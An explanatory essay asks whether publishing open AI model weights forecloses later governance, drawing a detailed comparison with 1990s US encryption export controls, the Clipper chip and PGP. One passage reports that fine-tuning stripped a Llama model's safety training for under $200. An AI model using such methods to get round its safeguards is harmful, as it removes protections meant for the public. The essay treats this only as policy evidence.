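# Does releasing open model weights foreclose future AI governance?

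## Open weights, AI controls and what foreclosure means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone may download. Governments are still deciding what rules they want for advanced AI, and some people worry that open release will rule out some of their options before they decide, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The usual precedent is the 1990s dispute over encryption, when encryption software spread around the world faster than the United States could restrict it.

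People fear that releasing open weights will lead to foreclosure, the loss of a control so complete that a later government could not restore it at acceptable cost. A control is any legal or technical means by which a government or a developer can limit who has, runs or changes a model. This definition of foreclosure depends heavily on what cost counts as acceptable. It excludes controls that have only become expensive and those that no government has yet adopted.

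### Weights, hosted models and downloads

A modern AI model is a network of simple units joined by a very large number of connections, and its weights are numbers that record how strong each connection is. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's answers, so the final weights contain what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights file and a short program to do the arithmetic can run the model without the training data or the developer's help.

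Producing that file costs far more than copying it. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with guidance from more than 100 experts. The files vary widely in size. Govrin, in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the largest open-weight model ever shipped at the time of its release, with 2.8 trillion parameters (here, the same as weights). At one byte per weight, the file takes up 2.8 terabytes. It fits on an ordinary hard disk but not in an ordinary computer's working memory, so almost anyone can keep a copy of it, but far fewer people can run it. Other open-weight models are small enough for a personal device, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to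 Global AI Safety*.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on a server that the developer or a cloud company runs. The user types a question into an app, or has a program send it through an API (an interface for software), and gets back only the answer. Claude and ChatGPT work this way. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale that runs from models no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to weights anyone can download. The step from server to download matters most for governance. Open-weight does not mean open-source. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and without their training code.

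A person who downloads weights can run the model in private, copy it, change it and pass it on. Changing it usually means fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model at a small fraction of the original cost. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing. People also merge models, compress them to run on cheaper hardware, build them into agents that use software tools, and upload the results for others to alter. They can do all this without the developer's cooperation, and the developer may never find out.

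### The controls at stake

Seven controls come up in the debate:

- Usage monitoring: the company hosting a model records what people ask of it and looks for abuse.
- Withdrawal of access: the host cuts off one user, one country or everybody.
- Built-in safeguards: the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, or puts filters around it.
- Weight security: the developer keeps unreleased weights away from thieves and leakers.
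- Compute limits: a government restricts the processing power available for training or running models, or attaches duties to using a lot of it.
- Licences for release: a developer must register or get permission before publishing weights.
- Rules on use: a law or a contract forbids particular uses, whoever runs the model.

A company that hosts its own model can cut off every user's access to it. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. If the weights had already been public, the same order could have shut down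 Anthropic's own service, but every downloaded copy would have kept running.

### Four meanings of "irreversible"

Writers routinely call the open release of model weights irreversible. In doing so, they conflate four claims that rest on different evidence, and some can be true while others are false.

The plainest sense of foreclosure is that nobody can recall the copies. This is true, and people who publish weights for a living accept it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, a Chinese company that makes open-weight models. It calls such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Bengio and colleagues likewise find no way to roll back every existing copy, but they add that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging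 Face can take a model down. They call this "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users", who may not find the file anywhere else. A motivated person can still get a copy that someone has rehosted or kept on a disk. Removal therefore stops some people but not everyone, and its value depends on who is likely to do the harm.

The further claim that a released model is beyond every control is largely true but overstated. A host can monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model, and Toh and Jain note that the developer loses each of these powers over any downloaded copy. A host can also fix a flaw for all users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on users to install the update. However, a copy still has to run somewhere, and Tse and colleagues observe that serving and fine-tuning the largest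 open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. Laws against fraud also still apply to anyone who commits it with a downloaded model.

A much bigger claim is that once open weights have spread, governments also lose their controls on models that do not exist yet. An essay in Just Security comes close to this, arguing that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when innovation has already spread through open releases and the communities that fine-tune them. But the essay is about who leads in AI, and a rule that fails to keep a rival country behind could still make developers test a model before they publish it.

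China cannot recall the model weights that DeepSeek has already released, but it can still require the company to register before releasing its next model abroad. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and people around the world were using its models well before the autumn of 2026. On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals cover overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but exclude access through APIs. The proposals were open for comment until 15 November, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) notes that a duty to register some transfers in advance had applied since 16 October. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account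 affiliated with state media announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use abroad.

China's registration requirement shows that earlier open releases did not stop a government from putting a condition on later ones. Registration is a mild form of control, however, and China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes a consultant, Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, as saying that export control does not mean an export ban in most cases. Two completed registrations do not show that Beijing would ever refuse one, and a Chinese rule does not affect weights that a company publishes in France or California. Developers can also decide to withhold later weights without a government order. Meta built much of its reputation in AI on open Llama releases, yet consensusdrift's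 *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that a later Meta model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing".

The remaining claim, about law and politics, is that so many companies now depend on open weights that no government could accept the consequences of restricting them. Lobbying against restrictions is certainly heavy, at least in the United States. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions, according to an article in Lawfare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that even Anthropic, a company known for closed models, took that side in July. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access and pointed to lower AI costs across industries, according to Dille's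 *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026). It is also unclear whether American courts would treat weights as constitutionally protected speech. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections whichever way the courts decide.

There is also political pressure to restrict open models. The same Lawfare article quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions are "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese models. A company that opposes a blanket ban does not necessarily oppose a safety test for the few most capable models. The political difficulty of imposing restrictions can rise or fall with an election, a court ruling or a bad accident. It is not irreversible in the way that copying a file is, though it tends to grow as more businesses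 come to rely on a technology.

### The Collingridge dilemma

That tendency is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes him as saying that by the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered its design and use, but could not have foreseen smog or leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but so many other things had developed around the car that changing it meant changing them too.

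The car took decades to become hard to control, but a developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to recall them on the first day, when the only evidence about the model's effects comes from tests before release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger telling Canadian legislators that present tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI in general, in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

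Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct and to keep future options open (economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value"). Taken literally, this favours hosting a model first, since the developer can always publish the weights later. Croy objects that flexibility costs money and means giving up other benefits, and that someone who cannot predict a technology's effects also cannot tell how much flexibility is worth having. The objection has force here because withholding weights disadvantages researchers who need to look inside a model, hospitals that must keep data on their own premises and speakers of languages that the big companies neglect.

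But Croy keeps the remedy, because ignorance comes in degrees. Croy argues that people could forecast the consequences of the electric car in 1990 far better than those of the car in 1908, because they already knew about cars. Open-weight models are more like the electric car, because closed models usually reach an ability some months earlier and give at least a partial preview.

Past regulation has also gone better than the dilemma in its starkest form would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews several decades of regulation and finds that control often does catch up, particularly where the way a technology causes harm is familiar or where a small number of competent organisations run the dangerous equipment. Industrial countries, for example, put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. The article adds that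 this works only if nature can withstand the delay without collapsing suddenly. A second condition, that the old technology wears out, matters more for weights. Regulators could clean up the fleet largely by setting standards for new cars, because old cars wear out. Weights do not, and a model that has fallen behind newer ones may still be good enough for somebody's purpose.

### What to ask of each control

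Controls differ in whether they act on copies of a model or on something scarce. Usage monitoring and withdrawal of access work only while the model sits on the host's server, and built-in safeguards last only while users cannot alter the weights. Weight security depends on secrecy, which a single leak can end, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Compute limits instead act on chips and data centres, which nobody can duplicate by downloading them. Such hardware is scarce for a model the size of Kimi K3, but hardly so for one that runs on a phone.

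It also matters whether a control has to cover models that are already public or only future ones. Requiring a licence to release a model may do a great deal about future models but can do nothing about those already public. The same is true of thresholds on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). That presumption can apply to next year's model however many copies of last year's are in circulation, but it is less useful if last year's model can already do the harm in question.

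Finally, some controls work only if every user obeys them, while others work if the large users do. A bank or a cloud company will usually respect a licence's rules on use because it has lawyers and something to lose, but other users may not. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Binding the few companies that run models at scale may be enough for harms that come from sheer volume, such as automated spam, but it is not enough for harms that one determined person can cause with a single copy.

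## How US encryption controls worked and why they were given up

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s the United States barely needed rules for it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had a near monopoly on the field, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study that Congress ordered. Computers then gave banks and other companies a reason to want encryption, and in the mid-1970s the government published a cipher for them to use, the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

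DES, like older ciphers, uses the same key to lock and unlock a message, so the two sides must first find a safe way to share that key. Public-key encryption removes this step. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) traces it to a 1976 paper by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. Each person makes a linked pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key will open it, and working out the private key from the public one would take impractically long. Two people who have never met can therefore write to each other in secret. The method is slow, so most programs use it only to share a short one-off key, then encrypt the message with an ordinary cipher such as DES.

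The NSA tried to control academic research on cryptography and mostly failed. Foley's *Regulating Contested Reality* (2019) recounts that by 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying arms-export rules to publications was unconstitutional. The NSA settled for a voluntary scheme in which academics could show it their papers before publication. Foreign companies could read the published description of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) and build their own versions. But American companies dominated the world software market, and they needed the government's permission to sell encryption abroad.

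### Export licences and the length of a key

American law did not limit the encryption that people could buy or use inside the United States, but the State Department classed encryption as a munition for export. The National Research Council compared the munitions list with the Commerce Department's list of goods that have both civilian and military uses. For items on the munitions list, the State Department could take as long as it liked over a licence, refuse it on very general grounds, and ignore foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get an equivalent product from another country. Exporters could not challenge its decisions in court. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days, needed specific grounds to refuse a licence, and had to consider foreign availability, and its decisions could be challenged in court.

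Software companies wanted their products on the Commerce list. In 1992 the government agreed with their trade association that mass-market programs could move there if their keys were at most 40 bits long. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for that limit and suspected it was a political compromise.

Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A code-breaker can try them all. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used this method with a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that rate, testing every key would take about 15 days. The student found the key in eight days, about the expected time, since on average the right key turns up halfway through the search.

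| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 830,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72 quadrillion | about 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years |

DES was less secure than its 56-bit key length suggests. The extra 16 bits multiply the work by 2¹⁶, so 65,536 such computers would still finish in 15 days. They would cost $5.4 billion, but a machine designed only to test DES keys would be far cheaper. Computers were also doubling in speed about every 18 months, and each doubling offsets one bit of key length. A 128-bit key, by contrast, would take a billion computers, each a billion times faster than the student's, 13 million years to break.

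According to the National Research Council, the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to give the government a close look at what companies were building. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose the ability to read foreign traffic whatever they did. The controls also left many Americans with weak encryption, because many companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product and sold the weak one at home too. Netscape did make two versions of its web browser, but most Americans used the one they could download, which had 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it too.

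### The Clipper chip

Export rules did not directly restrict encryption used within the United States, and by the early 1990s the FBI feared that it would make wiretaps useless. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that scrambled telephone calls with DES. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the government persuaded the company to replace DES with a new NSA design, and in return agreed to buy a large number of the devices at more than $1,000 each. The White House announced this design as the Clipper chip in April 1993. Clipper used key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of each encryption key for the authorities. Its use was voluntary, but companies that adopted it could export strong encryption.

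The chip ran a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack, with an 80-bit key. A panel of outside experts, whom the government invited to examine it, estimated that 36 years would pass before breaking Skipjack cost as little as breaking DES did then. (Skipjack's key had 24 more bits than that of DES, and 24 doublings at 18 months each take 36 years.) A wiretap on a Clipper telephone would have worked as follows:

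1. Each chip leaves the factory with a serial number and a permanent key of its own. The government splits a copy of that key into two parts and gives one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to the Treasury. Neither part is any use alone.
2. When a call begins, the two telephones agree on a fresh key for that call.
3. The caller's chip sends a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contains the chip's serial number, the call's key locked with the chip's permanent key, and a checksum, which is a short number for detecting errors. A further key, common to all the chips, locks the whole block.
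4. The receiving chip checks the block and refuses to decrypt the call unless the block passes.
5. Police with legal authority record the call, open the block with the common key and read the serial number. The two agencies look up that number and hand over their parts of the permanent key. The police combine the parts, unlock the call's key and listen.

The scheme depended on the receiving chip's check, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, reported that the check was weak. The receiving chip did not have the caller's permanent key, so it could not verify that the block contained the key to the call. It could only test the checksum, which was so short that a user could find, by trial and error, a block that the chip would accept but the police could not use. That user would then have the NSA's strong cipher without government access. NIST (1994) replied that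 the technology had clearly met its "basic design objective" of secure communication with lawful wiretaps. This was probably true for ordinary buyers, who would hardly go to the trouble, but the government had proposed the scheme because of criminals, who had strong reason to evade wiretaps.

Clipper was unpopular well before Blaze's discovery. Kehl and colleagues report that NIST received 320 public comments on it, two of them favourable, and that 80 per cent of Americans in a March 1994 poll opposed it. Only AT&T built a full product around the system. The government gave up the chip but kept the idea of storing copies of users' keys. In 1995 it offered to ease exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits if government-certified private agents held the copies. By 1996 it was calling the scheme "key recovery" and promoting it partly as a service for people who lose their keys.

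### PGP and its printed source code

In January 1991 Senator Joe Biden added a clause to a draft anti-terrorism bill that called on communications companies to let the government obtain the plain text of messages. The clause never became law, but it prompted the programmer Philip Zimmermann to speed up his work on a free program for encrypting email and files with public keys. He released it that year as Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. The program was posted only on American sites, and Zimmermann claimed to be sharing it only with fellow citizens, but it quickly spread around the world, according to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*.

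It was unclear whether anyone had broken the law. Mailing a disk to a foreign address was plainly an export, but the National Research Council could find no official document that settled whether putting a program on an American server was one too. A 1994 State Department letter seemed to allow this if the program was in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, with a notice saying it was only for users in the United States and Canada.

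The Customs Service opened a formal investigation into PGP's export in 1993, two months before the White House announced Clipper. Jarvis and Martin think someone may have encouraged the investigation to remove an obstacle to Clipper, though they have no direct evidence. Zimmermann lived under the threat of prosecution for three years. In 1996 the US Attorney's office in California announced that it would bring no charges, and gave no reason.

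PGP's supporters found a gap in the export rules, which restricted source code (the text of a program as programmers write it) on a disk but not on paper. The State Department had allowed the export of a cryptography textbook but not of a disk containing the same code. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it, so their copy was not an illegal export even under the strictest reading of the rules.

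### The retreat of 1996 to 2000

The government gave up the controls in stages. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. Their licences would lapse after six months unless they showed progress. In November President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce list. In September 1998 the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. A year later it announced plans to lift nearly all restrictions on retail products, regardless of key length, and new regulations did so in January 2000. Kehl and colleagues note that the regulations also freed openly published source code, which ended the legal doubt about programs like PGP.

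Jarvis and Martin date the end of key escrow as a policy to around late 1997, but the limits on key length lasted more than two years longer. To find out why escrow failed, they approached 55 people who might know, and in early 2021 interviewed the 11 who agreed. The interviewees included a former general counsel of the NSA, officials from the Clinton administration, a software lobbyist and several campaigners. Jarvis and Martin conclude that the decisive cause was the industry's argument that escrow would drive away foreign customers.

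### Free copies and foreign products

The people who ran US encryption policy say they were hardly troubled that encryption software such as PGP could be copied without limit, although that is the first explanation that comes to mind for why the controls were given up. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that PGP was "background noise". Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, said that the agency would happily have let amateurs write whatever they liked if it could have had a guarantee that no company making more than $10 million a year would do the same. It expected small developers to make mistakes that it could exploit. PGP was also so hard to use that few people bothered. The NSA worried about encryption that a large company built into ordinary products, where people would use it without thinking about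 it.

Foreign availability was a stronger argument because it concerned products that companies sold and supported. The Software Publishers Association, an industry lobby, counted 143 foreign encryption products in June 1993, against 133 American ones. By March 1996 Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had listed 1,181 products, including American ones. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. These surveys show that foreign buyers could find encryption, but they cannot show how fast the foreign supply grew because they counted different things.

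It is less certain whether such a buyer got good encryption. The National Research Council looked through material from Trusted Information Systems, which had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products. Even the brochures revealed weaknesses. A Danish product used DES but let people type the key as eight ordinary characters, so a key made only of letters would be equivalent to less than 40 bits. The committee had no reason to think that American stand-alone products were any better. It thought it mattered more that very few foreign companies built encryption into the software people already used. A government study in January 1996 had found no general-purpose program with encryption from any foreign manufacturer.

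In 1996 a determined foreigner could get strong encryption, but ordinary offices abroad mostly bought American software and used whatever encryption came with it. By the end of the decade, however, the George Washington University researchers judged foreign products to be, on average, as good as American ones. A subcommittee of the President's Export Council, which advises on trade, reported in 1998 that American companies were arranging for foreign partners to add the encryption they could not export themselves. The subcommittee believed the controls had helped create the foreign industry that was now undermining them.

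### The cost in lost sales

In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, forecast that the export controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The wide range reflected how little anyone knew about the likely losses. The argument that foreigners would refuse software with escrowed keys was also untested. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at it, and suggested that a company could have sold escrowed products in Turkey with the keys held there, under Turkish courts. But the NSA was in no position to dispute a sales forecast with Microsoft. Jim Dempsey, a civil-liberties lawyer, recalled that the argument became "an almost immovable object" whether or not it was true.

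The industry's argument that the controls would hurt its foreign sales was at least plausible. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and in 1997 other governments declined to join the key escrow scheme. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, refused to endorse key escrow in the spring, and the European Commission rejected it in October. A company that built in escrow to satisfy the US government would have had to compete in Europe with companies under no such obligation. There was also a security argument on the industry's side. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, thought it better for foreigners to buy an American product than an Israeli or Russian one that the US government knew nothing about.

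Industry's influence is the best-supported explanation for the end of escrow. McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor", and most of the other interviewees agreed, including some who had been on the government's side. But they were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and those who said the most about industry's influence had often worked for industry or lobbied alongside it.

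### The 1996 report and the 1998 machine

The government had often implied that critics would change their minds if they could see the classified evidence. The National Research Council's committee weakened that defence, because 13 of its 16 members had security clearances and concluded that the secret material was not essential to the argument. The committee recommended that the government relax export controls gradually but keep them, immediately make 56-bit DES easy to export, and pass no law against any form of encryption within the United States.

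A few months later Gore chose the same 56-bit threshold and called his plan "broadly consistent" with the committee's advice. But his plan made 56-bit exports depend on key recovery, a condition the committee had not attached. The committee had suggested requiring access for the authorities only from approved companies that wanted stronger encryption. Its report therefore probably influenced the threshold the government chose in 1996, but it cannot explain the 1999 decision, which went well beyond what the committee had proposed.

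The committee had also judged that DES would be "good enough" for most purposes for another decade, since only very well-funded organisations could hope to break it. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke a DES message in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000. The machine cost about three times as much as the MIT student's computer and solved a problem 65,536 times as hard.

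The machine came too late to affect key escrow, if the government had already given up on that in 1997. Its effect on the export limit is harder to judge. Two months later the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products, but a campaign group had just publicly broken encryption of that strength, which must have made the concession less attractive. In August 1999 the President's Export Council subcommittee recommended a limit of 128 bits for mass-market products, which was by then standard in electronic commerce. Online shops and banks would probably have pushed the limit up without the machine, but it made 56 bits very difficult to defend.

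### Courts, campaigners and Congress

Daniel Bernstein, Peter Junger and Phil Karn each sued, arguing that the export rules restrained free speech, but the judges disagreed and the litigation was unfinished when escrow ended. McConnell told Jarvis and Martin that the policy papers sent to the President never mentioned the cases. But Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, called the rulings the "main driver", together with public anger about privacy. He was also the only one of the 11 who thought industry had little influence.

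More than 50,000 people signed a petition against Clipper, a large number for the early internet, and a loose alliance of programmers, privacy groups and companies campaigned for years. Baker doubted the campaigners could have won alone, but thought "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins". Microsoft and other companies understood this and supported the civil-liberties groups.

In Congress, a bill to free encryption exports eventually attracted 258 sponsors, a majority of the House of Representatives. It never became law, but the White House may have retreated to avoid a defeat. Pednekar-Magal and Shields argued in 2003 that the White House knew Congress would kill Clipper if the administration did not withdraw it. Jarvis and Martin do not accept that Congress was the decisive cause, mainly because the people they interviewed gave it little weight. However, none of those people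 had served in Congress. The threat of legislation is also a more plausible explanation for the 1999 export decision than for the end of escrow in 1997.

Historians also disagree about how much Blaze's discovery mattered and about which side industry was on. Kehl and colleagues call the flaw he found "the final death blow" to the Clipper chip. Jarvis and Martin answer similar claims by noting that the government was still pursuing escrow three years later. Blaze believes that escrow would have failed even with a sound chip. It required expensive hardware just as software was making encryption almost free, and a central store of keys would have been an irresistible target for thieves. Separating the chip, which had failed by about 1995, from the wider escrow policy makes these accounts easier to reconcile.

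Foley writes that industry leaders supported Clipper because it promised easier exports. But 26 of the largest computer companies criticised the plan through their trade association within weeks of its announcement. They included AT&T, which was selling the Clipper telephone at the time.

### Beaten or abandoned?

The government launched Clipper in 1993 and kept the 40-bit limit until the end of 1996, years after PGP spread abroad in 1991, which suggests that free copying had not defeated the controls. The National Research Council still found in 1996 that the limit was having a "nontrivial" effect on the use of encryption abroad. But the limit had become much more costly to American software companies. When the government set it in 1992, the main customers for encryption were banks, which could get exemptions. By 1998 business customers treated encryption as "a checklist item", in the words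 of the President's Export Council subcommittee, and would not buy software without it, so the controls threatened the sales of one of the country's most successful industries.

The government, then, abandoned the control because its costs had grown, and diffusion was one of the reasons they had. If no foreign company had been able to supply strong encryption, customers abroad would have had to accept the weak American kind, and American companies would have lost far fewer sales. McConnell's recollection of the mood in late 1997 includes both explanations: the horses were out of the barn, so why hold back American industry? Officials were most concerned about the growth of commercial rivals, which took most of a decade, whereas PGP had spread abroad almost at once. The United States could have kept its limits in 1999, as it did for sanctioned countries, but it would have lost more and more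 business to foreign companies and gained less and less intelligence in return.

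## What governments could still regulate after encryption spread

The spread of encryption ended governments' attempts to control who could have the software, but it left them much else to regulate. By January 2000 American companies could sell strong encryption almost anywhere, and PGP had been free to anyone with an internet connection for more than eight years. Yet most phones, emails and web pages stayed unencrypted for at least another decade. Meanwhile, governments got much of what they wanted from the companies that held people's data, and several later passed laws requiring those companies to help.

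### How far the export limits slowed encryption

The American controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a review for the research organisation RAND. Motivated users could still get it, and Vermeer notes that they may have been the people the security agencies worried about most. The review does not estimate how much encryption the controls prevented, and its point about motivated users relies on the National Research Council's 1996 study.

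Comparing the years before and after the controls does not settle the matter, because encryption stayed uncommon long after they had gone. Online shops adopted it quickly to protect card payments. Other uses took much longer, counting from September 1999, when the White House announced that it would lift the limits:

| Milestone | Date | Years after September 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail starts encrypting connections between users and Google by default | January 2010 | 10 |
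| Apple and Google announce that new phones will encrypt stored data by default | September 2014 | 15 |
| WhatsApp finishes encrypting all messages from sender to receiver | April 2016 | 16 |
| Half the pages that Firefox users load are encrypted | January 2017 | 17 |
| Facebook Messenger starts encrypting personal chats by default | December 2023 | 24 |

In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, Whittaker (2024), president of the company behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, attributes the delay to commercial incentives. Shops needed customers to trust them with card numbers, but companies that relied on advertising wanted to know as much as possible about their users, and the large email providers left PGP-style encryption out of their standard service. This changed after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how much the agency was collecting. Technology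 companies then hurried to win back customers' trust.

If encryption remained rare for a decade without export limits, the limits cannot have been the only reason it was rare in the 1990s. Vermeer is probably right that they slowed its spread, but perhaps by less than its rarity at the time suggests. The delay also gave governments far more time to adapt than they would have had if everyone had started using PGP in 1991.

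### Weak encryption that outlived the rules

Vermeer lists lasting security flaws among the harms caused by the export controls. American companies could sell only weak encryption abroad, so the 1990s standard for secure web connections included weak "export-grade" methods alongside the strong ones. When a browser connects to a site, it sends a list of the methods it can use, and the site picks one. Many programmers left the export-grade methods on the list after 2000 because old methods that nobody chose seemed harmless.

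In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK that exploited these settings. An attacker positioned between the browser and the site, for instance on a café's wireless network, changes the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. A site that still supports it replies with a 512-bit public key. (Public keys must be much longer than the keys of a cipher like DES because an attacker can work out the private key by factoring a large number, which is far quicker than trying every key.) The browser should reject a weak key it didn't request, but a bug in Apple's browser and several others made them accept it. Factoring the number took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, after which the attacker could read and change the traffic. Many sites used the same weak key for every visitor until someone restarted the server, so the attacker could reuse the result.

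When the researchers first looked, more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade keys. The NSA's public website was vulnerable.

A similar weakness was found in 2023 in TETRA, a European radio standard that police forces, armed services and railways use in many countries. Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, found that one of the standard's ciphers reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits, which leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys. At the speed of the MIT student's computer in 1996, trying them all would take less than an hour and a half. The Dutch researchers needed about a minute on an ordinary laptop. The standards body had kept the cipher's design secret since the 1990s, so buyers could not check it. Vermeer links this flaw to export-grade encryption as well, though European export rules contributed to it along with American ones.

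No public evidence emerged that criminals had used FREAK on a large scale, so the harm is hard to measure. But the weak settings were much harder to withdraw than the rules that had produced them, because the US government lifted its limits with one set of regulations, while removing the old ciphers depended on thousands of programmers, website owners and radio operators, some of whom did not know they were using them.

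### Wiretaps, stored data and what remained of export control

The United States never abolished its export rules for encryption. Companies can sell most retail products abroad without an individual licence, but they must submit some products for government review, file annual reports on others and stay out of embargoed countries. Since 2021, programmers who publish source code for standard encryption have not had to notify the government. Officials still learn something about what companies are selling through these rules, but the rules hardly affect the strength of the encryption that ordinary customers get.

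Wiretap law kept more of its effect. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires telephone carriers to build networks that police can wiretap with a court order. In 2005 regulators extended this requirement to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. A carrier does not have to decrypt what customers encrypt unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key. The law therefore gives police little help with end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and the receiver's devices have the keys.

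Police could get a lot of information without breaking encryption, because companies kept so much readable data on their servers. Whittaker gives the example of Jessica Burgess, a mother in Nebraska who helped her daughter get an abortion in 2022. Meta handed over the pair's unencrypted Facebook messages, which became key evidence in convicting both. Even when messages are encrypted, a company may still have metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when.

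Whittaker suspects that American officials gave up on restricting encryption partly because they could see this supply of data coming. In 1997 the Clinton administration had endorsed advertising as the way to pay for the commercial internet and set no limits on what private companies could collect about people. The timing fits, but Whittaker admits to having "no hard proof". From 2000 the NSA also ran a programme called BULLRUN, in which it sought companies' cooperation and tried to weaken encryption where it could not get the data another way. The agency allegedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to put a vulnerability into software that RSA sold.

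### Hacking under a warrant

Encryption protects a message in transit, but the phones at either end have to display it, so police who can get into a phone can read the message there. Since the 2010s, courts in several countries have authorised police to do this, usually by exploiting a flaw in the phone's software.

The best-known American case began in 2016, when the Justice Department asked a court to make Apple write software to unlock the iPhone of a dead gunman in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the department dropped the case after an outside company sold the FBI a way to unlock the phone. The price was reportedly about $900,000, which is too high for the police to open many phones this way.

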